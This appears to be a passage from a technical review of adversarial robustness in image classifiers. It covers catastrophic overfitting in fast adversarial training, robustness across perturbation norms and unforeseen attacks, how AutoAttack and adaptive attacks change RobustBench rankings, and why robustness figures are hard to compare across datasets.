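Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped because it exposed the network to perturbations from the whole budget instead of only its corners, where every value changes by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations into the corners during training, and robust accuracy hardly changed (50.64% against 50.48%). They also found that FGSM worked about as well without a random start if they shortened its step to 7/255. The random start therefore seems to help mainly by making perturbations smaller, which keeps them where the gradient is still accurate. It also stops helping at larger budgets, since training with the recommended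 step size collapsed at 10/255.

The problem also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found it with another one-step attack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it with two-step PGD at larger budgets.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every few batches to see catastrophic overfitting in detail. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back toward the robust average.

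To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step training with averaged weights (50.49%), and took roughly half the time. Four runs are too few to show that resets solve the problem. In one collapsed run, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high although the network had lost its robustness on the test set, so the trigger can also miss a collapse.

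Other researchers explain the collapse differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a backdoor, with the perturbation acting as a trigger that identifies the class. This is close to label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to the network forgetting features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, which concerns the weights, because they describe what the network computes with those weights. But the forgetting could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

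### When the norm changes

A stronger attack within the same budget exposes both of these failures, but it does not show how a model handles perturbations outside that budget. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested this on MNIST with the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. In the table below, each column is a model and each row is a set of attacks.

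| Attacks | Trained on L-infinity | Trained on L2 | Trained on L1 | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| L-infinity, budget 0.3 | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 62.7% |
| L2, budget 2.0 | 13.6% | 69.2% | 38.5% | 67.9% |
| L1, budget 10 | 4.2% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| All attacks | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 58.4% |

The last row gives the union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. It can be lower than every other figure in its column because different attacks may succeed on different images.

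The L-infinity model fails under L1 attacks even though its training perturbations were larger in total. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L1 length of about 235, far above the L1 budget of 10. But an L1 attacker can use the whole budget on ten pixels, turning each from black to white. Maini and colleagues found that some filters in the L-infinity model's first layer act as thresholds. Such a filter can block a change of 0.3 to a black pixel, but a change of 1 passes through.

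Thresholds also mask gradients. Several of the MNIST models looked reasonably robust under PGD in all three norms, and only gradient-free attacks showed that they were not. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with L1 PGD was reasonably robust to that attack, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when the test included decision-based attacks at the same L1 budget.

The model in the last column was trained with multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes one candidate step for each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. Compared with training on L-infinity attacks alone, MSD lowered L-infinity accuracy by almost 28 points on MNIST, but only from 50.7% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under the union from 15.6% to 47.0%. Testing under a different norm does not always lower accuracy. The L-infinity model did better under L2 (57.3%) than under L-infinity, and its low accuracy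 under the union came almost entirely from L1 attacks.

Recent work also finds that models trained on L-infinity attacks can be weak against attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below L-infinity accuracy, and that L1 attacks consistently revealed weaknesses in the models trained on L-infinity. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a CIFAR-10 defence trained on L-infinity ranks first under that norm and in the bottom half under the others. But training on one norm doesn't always produce a narrow defence, since three ImageNet models in the same paper rank near the top under all four norms tested.

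*Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised networks, reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, against 35.84%. On both datasets, it still misclassified most images under at least one norm.

Union accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because there is no rule for matching an L1 budget to an L-infinity limit of 8/255. *S2O* (2026), for example, reports results for two sets of budgets, one with an L-infinity limit of 2/255 and the other with 8/255. Even with the same models, a larger L1 budget would widen the gaps that *Auto-ART* measured.

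### Attacks outside the usual norms

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them with attacks that most of the models had not been trained against. Some of these attacks warp the image or add fog or snow, with the details chosen to fool the model. The score for each attack is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. The unforeseen score is the average of these scores over six attacks.

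| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by almost five points. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it, since the L2 model had similar clean accuracy and a much higher unforeseen score. Training on L-infinity and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

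A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has 19 attacks, eight of which make up the main benchmark. The attacker has the model's weights and runs PGD on the settings of an effect, such as the brightness of each snowflake. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 1.6% accuracy over the eight attacks. Adversarial training raised this to 10.0% when done against L-infinity attacks at 8/255 and to 13.9% when done against L2 attacks.

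Large modern models did better, even without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 4/255 but averaged 19.2% on the eight unfamiliar attacks. The best model, DINOv2, averaged 27.7%. These averages overstate robustness against an attacker who can choose whichever attack works best. DINOv2's accuracy was 46.2% under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons, but 14.2% under Snow, so its union accuracy over all eight can be at most 14.2%.

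On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, a data-augmentation method, to L-infinity training at 4/255 raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%, and a method that trains on several norms reached 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the 51.1% with 21.4% for the best single-norm model, but elsewhere they list 45.8% for an L2-trained model, so the gain may be closer to five points than to thirty.

### How far a defence must generalise

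Maini and colleagues note that developers generally don't intend adversarial defences to resist perturbations other than those they were designed for. There are good reasons to judge a defence only by its stated threat model. A claim to resist perturbations of up to 8/255 can be tested and refuted, whereas no model can resist changes of any size. Wider protection can also reduce accuracy against the original attack, as it did on MNIST.

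Kang and colleagues object that real attackers do not have to follow the defender's threat model. They give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. An attacker who can alter an image file can usually make a few large changes as easily as many small ones. For a deployed system, the norm under which the model is least accurate therefore matters most, and the MNIST model with 90.3% accuracy under L-infinity offers almost no protection.

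*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formally defines the second position. An adversary is unforeseen if it can use every perturbation the defender trained for, plus others. Accuracy against such an adversary can't exceed accuracy under the training threat model. If the defender trained on L-infinity attacks, testing on the union of L-infinity and L2 attacks meets this definition, but testing on L2 attacks alone doesn't.

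Both positions can be right, because a developer can fairly limit a paper's claim to one norm, but whoever deploys the model has to consider what an attacker could change. Limiting the claim doesn't excuse label leaking or catastrophic overfitting, since the perturbations that expose them lie within the stated budget.

### A minimum set of unfamiliar attacks

The training attack alone would have missed all of these failures. A small set of additional tests would have found them:

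- PGD with many steps and several restarts, at the training budget. Very short runs are not enough: in Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network collapsed.
- An attack without gradients, at the same budget, to catch masking that also defeats PGD.
- Both kinds of attack under L1 and L2, with the union accuracy reported alongside the separate figures.
- At least one attack outside these norms, such as Elastic or Snow, if the developer claims robustness to attacks in general.

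The first two tests apply to any claim of robustness, even one limited to a single norm. The other two are informative only if the developer has not used them in training or tuning. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore forbid training on their eight main attacks and let developers tune their defences on the other eleven.

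## How attack strength changes the ranking of defences

Developers usually test a new defence with attacks that they choose and tune themselves, then compare the result with figures that other developers got from their own attacks. A defence can therefore rank above another because its developers attacked it less effectively. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove this source of error by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every model.

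### Four attacks and a worst-case rule

Three of the attacks use the model's gradients and one uses only its scores. The last two columns come from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) and show the number of passes through the network for an image that survives every attack.

| Attack | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
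| APGD with targeted DLR loss | 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one attack succeeds, so it takes longest on the most robust models.

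AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B fools it on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but the model classifies only images 6 to 10 correctly under both, so the combined accuracy is 50%. The combined accuracy would be 70% if both attacks had fooled the model on the same three images, and 40% if there had been no overlap. An evaluator therefore needs to know which images each attack succeeded on, as well as the separate accuracies, to work out the combined accuracy.

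The benefit of combining attacks varies between models. On a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 59.54% and all four together reduced it to 59.53%, a difference of one image in 10,000. On a model by Wang and Zhang, the figures were 29.10% and 26.93%, a difference of 217 images.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had published, and for the exception the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those.

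The table shows four of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, with each model's rank among the 25 in brackets. All four were trained with some form of adversarial training.

| Model | Published accuracy | APGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% (1st) | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% (17th) |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% (2nd) | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% (22nd) |
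| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% (3rd) | 61.74% | 66.63% | 59.53% (1st) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% (17th) | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% (10th) |

Of the five models with the highest published accuracies, only the one by Carmon and colleagues stayed in the top 15.

An evaluator who ran only one white-box and one black-box attack could have missed this. The four models ranked in their published order under APGD with cross-entropy, and the first three were almost level under Square Attack. The difference appeared under the targeted attacks. APGD with the DLR loss left Zhang and Xu's model with 37.54% accuracy and Wang and Zhang's with 29.73%, but left the model by Carmon and colleagues with 59.54%.

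Some of the published figures were measured on only part of the test set. That could shift a result by a few points, but it cannot explain a fall of 30 or 40 points.

### Why uneven errors do the most harm

The amount by which an attack overstates accuracy, its error, can differ between models. For two models A and B,

measured difference = true difference + (error for A − error for B)

Overstating the accuracy of two defences by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. If AutoAttack's figures are treated as the true ones, the published accuracies of the models by Carmon and colleagues and by Mądry and colleagues were both about three points too high, and the gap between them barely changed, from 15.46 points before the re-evaluation to 15.49 after it. The published accuracy of Zhang and Xu's model was 32 points too high, and that model fell from 6 points above the model by Carmon and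 colleagues to 23 points below it.

Large overestimates of robustness also tend to occur at the top of a ranking, because they raise a model's rank. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models, the five with the highest published accuracies lost an average of 25.7 points under AutoAttack, and the other 20 lost an average of 7.9. At the extreme, a model with no real robustness can rank above every robust one. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models that keep 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, although other attacks can break them completely. Their gradients are masked even though every component is differentiable.

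Misleading rankings can send research in the wrong direction. Sixteen of the 25 models had higher published accuracies than the model by Mądry and colleagues, a standard baseline, but seven of those 16 were less robust than it under AutoAttack.

When errors in measured robustness differ between defences, they can distort the size of an improvement even if the ranking is right. Croce and Hein also tested three variants of a randomised defence called JEM, with published accuracies of 19.8%, 41.8% and 47.6%. They attacked the first variant and reused the perturbations on the other two, because the randomness had little effect. The new accuracies were 6.36%, 8.15% and 9.92%. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst variants shrank from almost 28 percentage points to less than four.

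A weaker attack can exaggerate the difference between two defences, even when both face the same attack. Liu and colleagues ran APGD on two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture. It succeeded on 57.28% of images for the model with standard adversarial training and 49.37% for the model trained with MART, an apparent advantage of 7.9 points for MART. With all of AutoAttack, the success rates were 58.70% and 55.10%, so the advantage was 3.6 points.

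Testing every model with the same shortened attack does not guarantee the same error for each, as the MART example shows. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which used a reduced AutoAttack that overstated accuracy by about half a point, makes the common argument that its comparisons are unaffected because every model had the same settings. This argument is reasonable for gaps of several points but unsafe for gaps of a few tenths.

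### Why one kind of attack is not enough

Three CIFAR-10 models from the 2020 re-evaluation show how badly a single attack can fail. The budget is 8/255 for the first and third models and almost the same, 0.031, for the second.

| Model | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
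| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

APGD with cross-entropy barely lowers the accuracy of the model by Pang and colleagues from its clean value of 93.52%. Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowers it far more, which is one of the warning signs of a masked gradient. But Square Attack's figure of 36% is also much too high, since the other two white-box attacks succeed on every image. A developer who used Square Attack to check the APGD result would have discovered the problem but still greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

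The model by Xiao and colleagues uses k-Winners-Take-All, the defence whose loss jumps between plateaus. Square Attack is more effective against it than any of the three white-box attacks, and FAB does not fool it on a single additional image. The gradient attacks still help, because they break some images that Square Attack misses. Even combined, the attacks greatly overestimated the model's robust accuracy. RobustBench now lists it as 7.40%, from one restart of APGD with cross-entropy and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

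On the model by Chan and colleagues, the black-box Square Attack leaves accuracy at 71.43%, while a single run of the white-box attack APGD with cross-entropy loss reduces it to 2.06%.

Croce and Hein compared the model accuracy under each attack with the accuracy under the best single attack on the same model. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, about 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for APGD with targeted DLR. APGD with targeted DLR also gave the lowest accuracy most often on every dataset except MNIST, so it is the best choice for an evaluator who has time for only one attack.

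### How stable AutoAttack's rankings are now

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Researchers have since looked for perturbations that it misses, either with stronger general attacks or with attacks adapted to a specific defence.

General attacks have changed the ranking little. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim for the wrong classes with the highest scores, but those are not always the easiest to reach. Suppose one wrong class trails the correct class's score by 2 and another by 3, and each unit of movement closes the first gap by 1 and the second by 3. The attacker must move two units to reach the first class but only one to reach the second. The MALT attack ranks classes by this distance and then runs only targeted APGD. According to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, it is three to five times as fast as AutoAttack. On nine leading CIFAR-100 and ImageNet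 models, it gave accuracies up to 0.07 percentage points lower, and the order of the models did not change.

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced APGD with their own attack, SDM, inside AutoAttack. This raised the success rate by 0.25 to 0.54 points on four defences, each tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The defences kept the same order on both datasets.

The 17 attacks that Xie and colleagues combined changed the ranking of the ten models they tested. Nine of the models lost between 0.07 and 0.18 points compared with AutoAttack. Losses this similar could only have reordered models within 0.11 points of each other, and the nine stayed in the same order. The tenth model, by Bai and colleagues, fell from 68.06% to 67.07%, which moved it from third place to fifth. Unlike most of the others, it mixes the outputs of a standard network and a robust one. The PMA+ attack, which takes less compute,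 gave 67.91%, which would have left the model in third place.

Attacks adapted to one defence have caused much larger shifts. For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy its maintainers have recorded under any valid attack. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for 8/255, these two figures differ by more than 0.2 percentage points for only five of 99 entries. One is k-Winners-Take-All. Three others are existing robust models with an added component, and the CIFAR-100 leaderboard has a similar case. The table compares each of these four modified models with the model it was built on.

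| Added component | Dataset | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a different model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The component appeared to improve robustness every time under AutoAttack, but to reduce it slightly under the stronger attack. MeanSparse removes small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. Small changes to these features then have no effect, so the gradient there is zero. The stronger attack used BPDA to get around this problem. For the Neural ODE model, the stronger attack supplemented AutoAttack with perturbations computed on the original model. An attacker who knew which model the developers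 had started from could have computed these perturbations without the defended model's weights.

After these corrections, the first MeanSparse model is second on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, behind the model it modifies, whereas AutoAttack's figures would put it first. The same happened on CIFAR-100. The second MeanSparse model dropped from third to seventh, and the Neural ODE model from fifth to 16th. RobustBench automatically marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the Neural ODE model but not for the MeanSparse models, so there was no warning about the error that affected first place.

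The largest recent shift comes from *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examines a defence that gives each class a second, "dummy" output. During training, the model learns to assign a perturbed picture of a cat, for example, to a "dummy cat" class, which counts as "cat" in the final prediction. AutoAttack tries to push the cat score below the score of some other class. Raising the dummy cat score is enough to do this, so the search often ends at a perturbation that leaves the final prediction unchanged.

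The adapted attack lowers both cat scores together and adjusts how much weight each one gets. AutoAttack also had useful gradients to follow, but it used them to optimise the wrong objective. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a leading version of the defence had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the adapted attack. Those accuracies would place it about 37th and about 93rd on the current RobustBench leaderboard. Another version had 56.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, 35.60% under 100 iterations of the adapted attack, and 26.42% under a longer run that also targeted individual classes.

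A stronger attack also reversed the ranking of two diffusion-based purification defences, GDMP and DiffPure. The published accuracies were 90.10% for GDMP and 70.64% for DiffPure. With the stronger attack, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measured 40.97% for GDMP and 55.96% for DiffPure, so DiffPure went from 19 points behind to 15 points ahead.

AutoAttack's ranking is therefore fairly reliable for adversarially trained models of conventional design, even when their scores differ by only a few tenths of a point. It is much less reliable for models with an unusual component, and new defences often consist of such a component, so RobustBench invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks. But an entry's two figures may agree only because nobody has attacked the model again, or because the new result has not reached the leaderboard. The model by Bai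 and colleagues is still listed at 68.06%, above two models that did better against the 17 combined attacks.

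## Comparing robustness across datasets

Two robustness results often come from different datasets. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data, such as fraud records, and found that 32 of the 61 datasets appeared in only one study. Image researchers share more datasets, but running the same attack on each one does not make the figures comparable, because the attack's estimate can be close to the true robust accuracy on one dataset and far from it on another.

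### One attack on three datasets

Croce and Hein list each model's accuracy under Square Attack alone beside its accuracy under all of AutoAttack. The table compares three adversarially trained models, the first two from Mądry and colleagues and the third from Engstrom and colleagues.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity budget | 0.3 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.53% | 87.14% | 63.4% |
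| Square Attack alone | 88.56% | 53.10% | 46.8% |
| Best single white-box attack | 90.57% | 44.28% | 27.7% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% | 27.6% |
| Overestimate by Square Attack | 0.06 points | 9.06 points | 19.2 points |
| Share of AutoAttack's successes that Square Attack found | 99% | 79% | 46% |

The CIFAR-10 model scores 6.3 points higher than the ImageNet model under Square Attack alone and 16.4 points higher under AutoAttack.

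The white-box attacks, by contrast, are least reliable on MNIST, where the best of them overstates accuracy by 2.07 points, compared with 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. Square Attack, which is black-box, gave the lowest accuracy of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for the lowest on the ninth. Among the 28 CIFAR-10 models tested at about 8/255, it gave the lowest accuracy only on k-Winners-Take-All.

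Croce and Hein used the full test sets of 10,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 images for ImageNet, so the figure of 27.6% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The overestimate of 19.2 points is the share of images on which another attack succeeded and Square Attack failed, so its standard error is about 1.2 points. A difference of ten points from CIFAR-10 is too large to be due to chance.

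### Why the error differs

One possible cause is input size. An MNIST image has 784 values, a CIFAR-10 image 3,072 and a typical ImageNet input about 150,000. AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries per image regardless of size, or about six per value on MNIST, fewer than two on CIFAR-10 and one for every 30 values on ImageNet.

Andriushchenko and colleagues proved a convergence result for a variant of the attack, assuming a smooth loss and no perturbation budget. It limits how steep the loss can still be at the best point the search has visited. With their constants and the best step size, this limit is proportional to

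√(d ÷ (pT))

where d is the number of input values, p is the share of the image that each square covers and T is the number of queries. To keep the same guarantee with squares of the same relative size, T has to grow in proportion to d. ImageNet would then need about 192 times as many queries as MNIST, if the losses were equally smooth.

Input size can't be the whole explanation, because Square Attack broke an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 in 73 queries on average. That test used a perturbation budget of 0.05, about three times 4/255, and many perturbations succeed against an undefended model. Large inputs probably matter most when the model is robust and the budget is small, because the search then has to find one of the few perturbations that work.

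Masked gradients are a second possible cause, and they mainly affect white-box results. The MNIST model by Atzmon and colleagues kept 99.10% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 94.16% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss, but 90.86% under the black-box Square Attack. Threshold filters like those Maini and colleagues found in an MNIST model may cause the masking.

If the white-box attacks are weak on MNIST, AutoAttack's figure there is mostly Square Attack's result. Square Attack's error of 0.06 points could then be small simply because the AutoAttack figure it is compared with is also too high. A certified lower bound on robust accuracy helps to check this. The most robust MNIST model in the comparison has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and Square Attack left it with 93.97%, so Square Attack's error on that model is at most 0.65 points. No such bound is available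 for the model in the table.

The three models also differ in architecture and training. Comparing two models from the same developers partly controls for these differences, although the budget may still change with the dataset.

| Developers | Norm | Overestimate by Square Attack on the first dataset | On the second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | L-infinity | MNIST: under 0.2 points | CIFAR-10: 6.4 points |
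| Engstrom and colleagues | L-infinity | CIFAR-10: 8.9 points | ImageNet: 19.2 points |
| Engstrom and colleagues | L2 | CIFAR-10: 11.7 points | ImageNet: 18.3 points |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | L-infinity | CIFAR-10: 7.1 points | CIFAR-100: 5.8 points |
| Rice and colleagues | L-infinity | CIFAR-10: 8.0 points | CIFAR-100: 4.6 points |

The error grows with image size in the first three pairs. The last two have the same image size and budget, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a slightly smaller error, so the number of classes is unlikely to be the cause. Running Square Attack with 50,000 queries on the ImageNet model would test the input-size explanation more directly.

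### What a perfect attack would not fix

Even the exact robust accuracies of all three models would measure resistance to perturbations of very different sizes. The MNIST budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change a pixel value by up to 76 steps of 1/255, while the budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet allow eight and four steps.

One perturbation budget doesn't suit every dataset. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports the distances between images of different classes. In a dataset of German traffic signs, the closest such pair differs by at most 0.07 in any value. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker could turn one of these signs into the other, so no classifier could be robust on both. On MNIST, the closest pair in the paper's sample differs by 0.88 in at least one pixel.

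The same L-infinity budget allows a perturbation with a larger L2 length when images have a higher resolution. If a perturbation changes each of an image's d values by the full budget ε, its L2 length is ε√d, which is 8.4 on MNIST, 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget per value is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but the maximum L2 length is 3.5 times as large.

The baseline for robust accuracy depends on the number of classes in the dataset. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the same class has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, at any perturbation budget.

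Pixel scaling can cause errors that are easy to miss. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 on the original scale becomes 32/255 on the network's scale. An evaluator who applies 8/255 after this step is testing at 2/255 on the original scale.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

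Differences in clean accuracy are the easiest to correct for. Djilani and colleagues report success rates instead of robust accuracy to account for them. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of initially correct predictions that remain correct under attack.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 90% | 51% | 44% |
| Square Attack alone | 90% | 61% | 74% |

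Counting only the images that each model classifies correctly before any attack reduces the gap between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models under AutoAttack from 16.4 points to 7.0. More than half of the original gap therefore came from images that the ImageNet model misclassified without an attack.

The ratio does not correct for the attack's own error and can make the effect of that error worse. Under Square Attack alone, the ImageNet model appears more robust than the CIFAR-10 model (74% against 61%), but the order reverses under AutoAttack. The ratio also does not adjust for differences in budget, resolution and classes.

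The ratio of robust to clean accuracy can also mislead within a single dataset, because the images that a less accurate model gets right may be easier ones. The CIFAR-10 model that Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM has 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy, a ratio of 52%. The model by Mądry and colleagues has a lower ratio, 51%, but classifies more images correctly both with and without the attack. Someone choosing a model to deploy would care more about those accuracies than about the ratio.

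### The same pictures with different pixel values

To isolate the effect of the data on robustness, Ding, Lui and colleagues changed the pixel values of images while keeping their content recognisable (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, 2019). They trained and tested a new network on each version.

In a theoretical example, the inputs are spread evenly over all possible images with d values between 0 and 1. In one task, the class depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. In another, it depends on whether the average of all the values does. Without an attack, a perfect classifier makes no errors on either task. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can flip its predictions on a share 2ε of the inputs in the first task and at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) in the second. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, these shares are about 6% and at least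 about 92%. The second share is larger because the average of many random values is nearly always close to 0.5, and the attacker can shift all the values together.

For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues pushed pixel values towards 0 or 1 with

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and larger values of p increase the contrast. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. Up to p = 16, networks with ordinary training had almost the same clean accuracy as on the original images. The accuracy of the adversarially trained networks at 8/255 changed much more.

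| Version of CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| High contrast, p = 16 | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Lowering the contrast instead, with p = 1, reduced accuracy under PGD to 33.0%.

A network can resist small changes to a high-contrast image by learning thresholds, since a change of 8/255 rarely moves a nearly black value past the middle of the range. Thresholds can also mask gradients, and the test used only ten steps of PGD, so part of the 36.5-point rise could come from the attack missing adversarial examples that exist. Attack error can't explain the results of a certified training method on MNIST, because certification doesn't rely on an attack. The method left 37.70% of the original test images misclassified or without a proof of robustness, compared with 3.00% after every pixel was rounded to black or white.

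A dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to defend. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that kept only the edges of the clothes. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 92.7% on the full pictures and 88.3% on the edges. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 65.3% on the full pictures and 86.6% on the edges.

Making CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker hardly changed the clean accuracy of normally trained models but greatly changed the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models. Two companies that photograph the same objects with different camera settings could therefore measure different robustness for the same training method.

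### Distance between classes

Datasets might differ in robustness because their classes are different distances apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest L-infinity distance between two training images of different classes. They removed a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

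If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. It computes the distance from an input to each class and chooses the nearest class. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the class of cats is still the nearest.

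The table compares half the measured distance with the budgets researchers usually choose. Yang and colleagues assumed smaller budgets for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual budget | Budget as a share of half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 | 81% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 8/255 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 8/255 | 30% |
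| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 4/255 | 17% |

All four budgets are below the limit, so overlapping classes do not force a robust model to be inaccurate on these images. But the distances do not explain why MNIST models are so robust. MNIST has the largest budget in the table relative to the distance between its classes, yet its models keep the most accuracy.

The smallest distance between images also depends on how many one compares, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a close pair. Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the training set.

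To test the effect of distance, Ding and colleagues rescaled ordinary and black-and-white MNIST images until their average distances between classes matched those of a blurred version. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy still differed, at 91.3% on the blurred images, 94.6% on the ordinary ones and 98.6% on the black-and-white ones.

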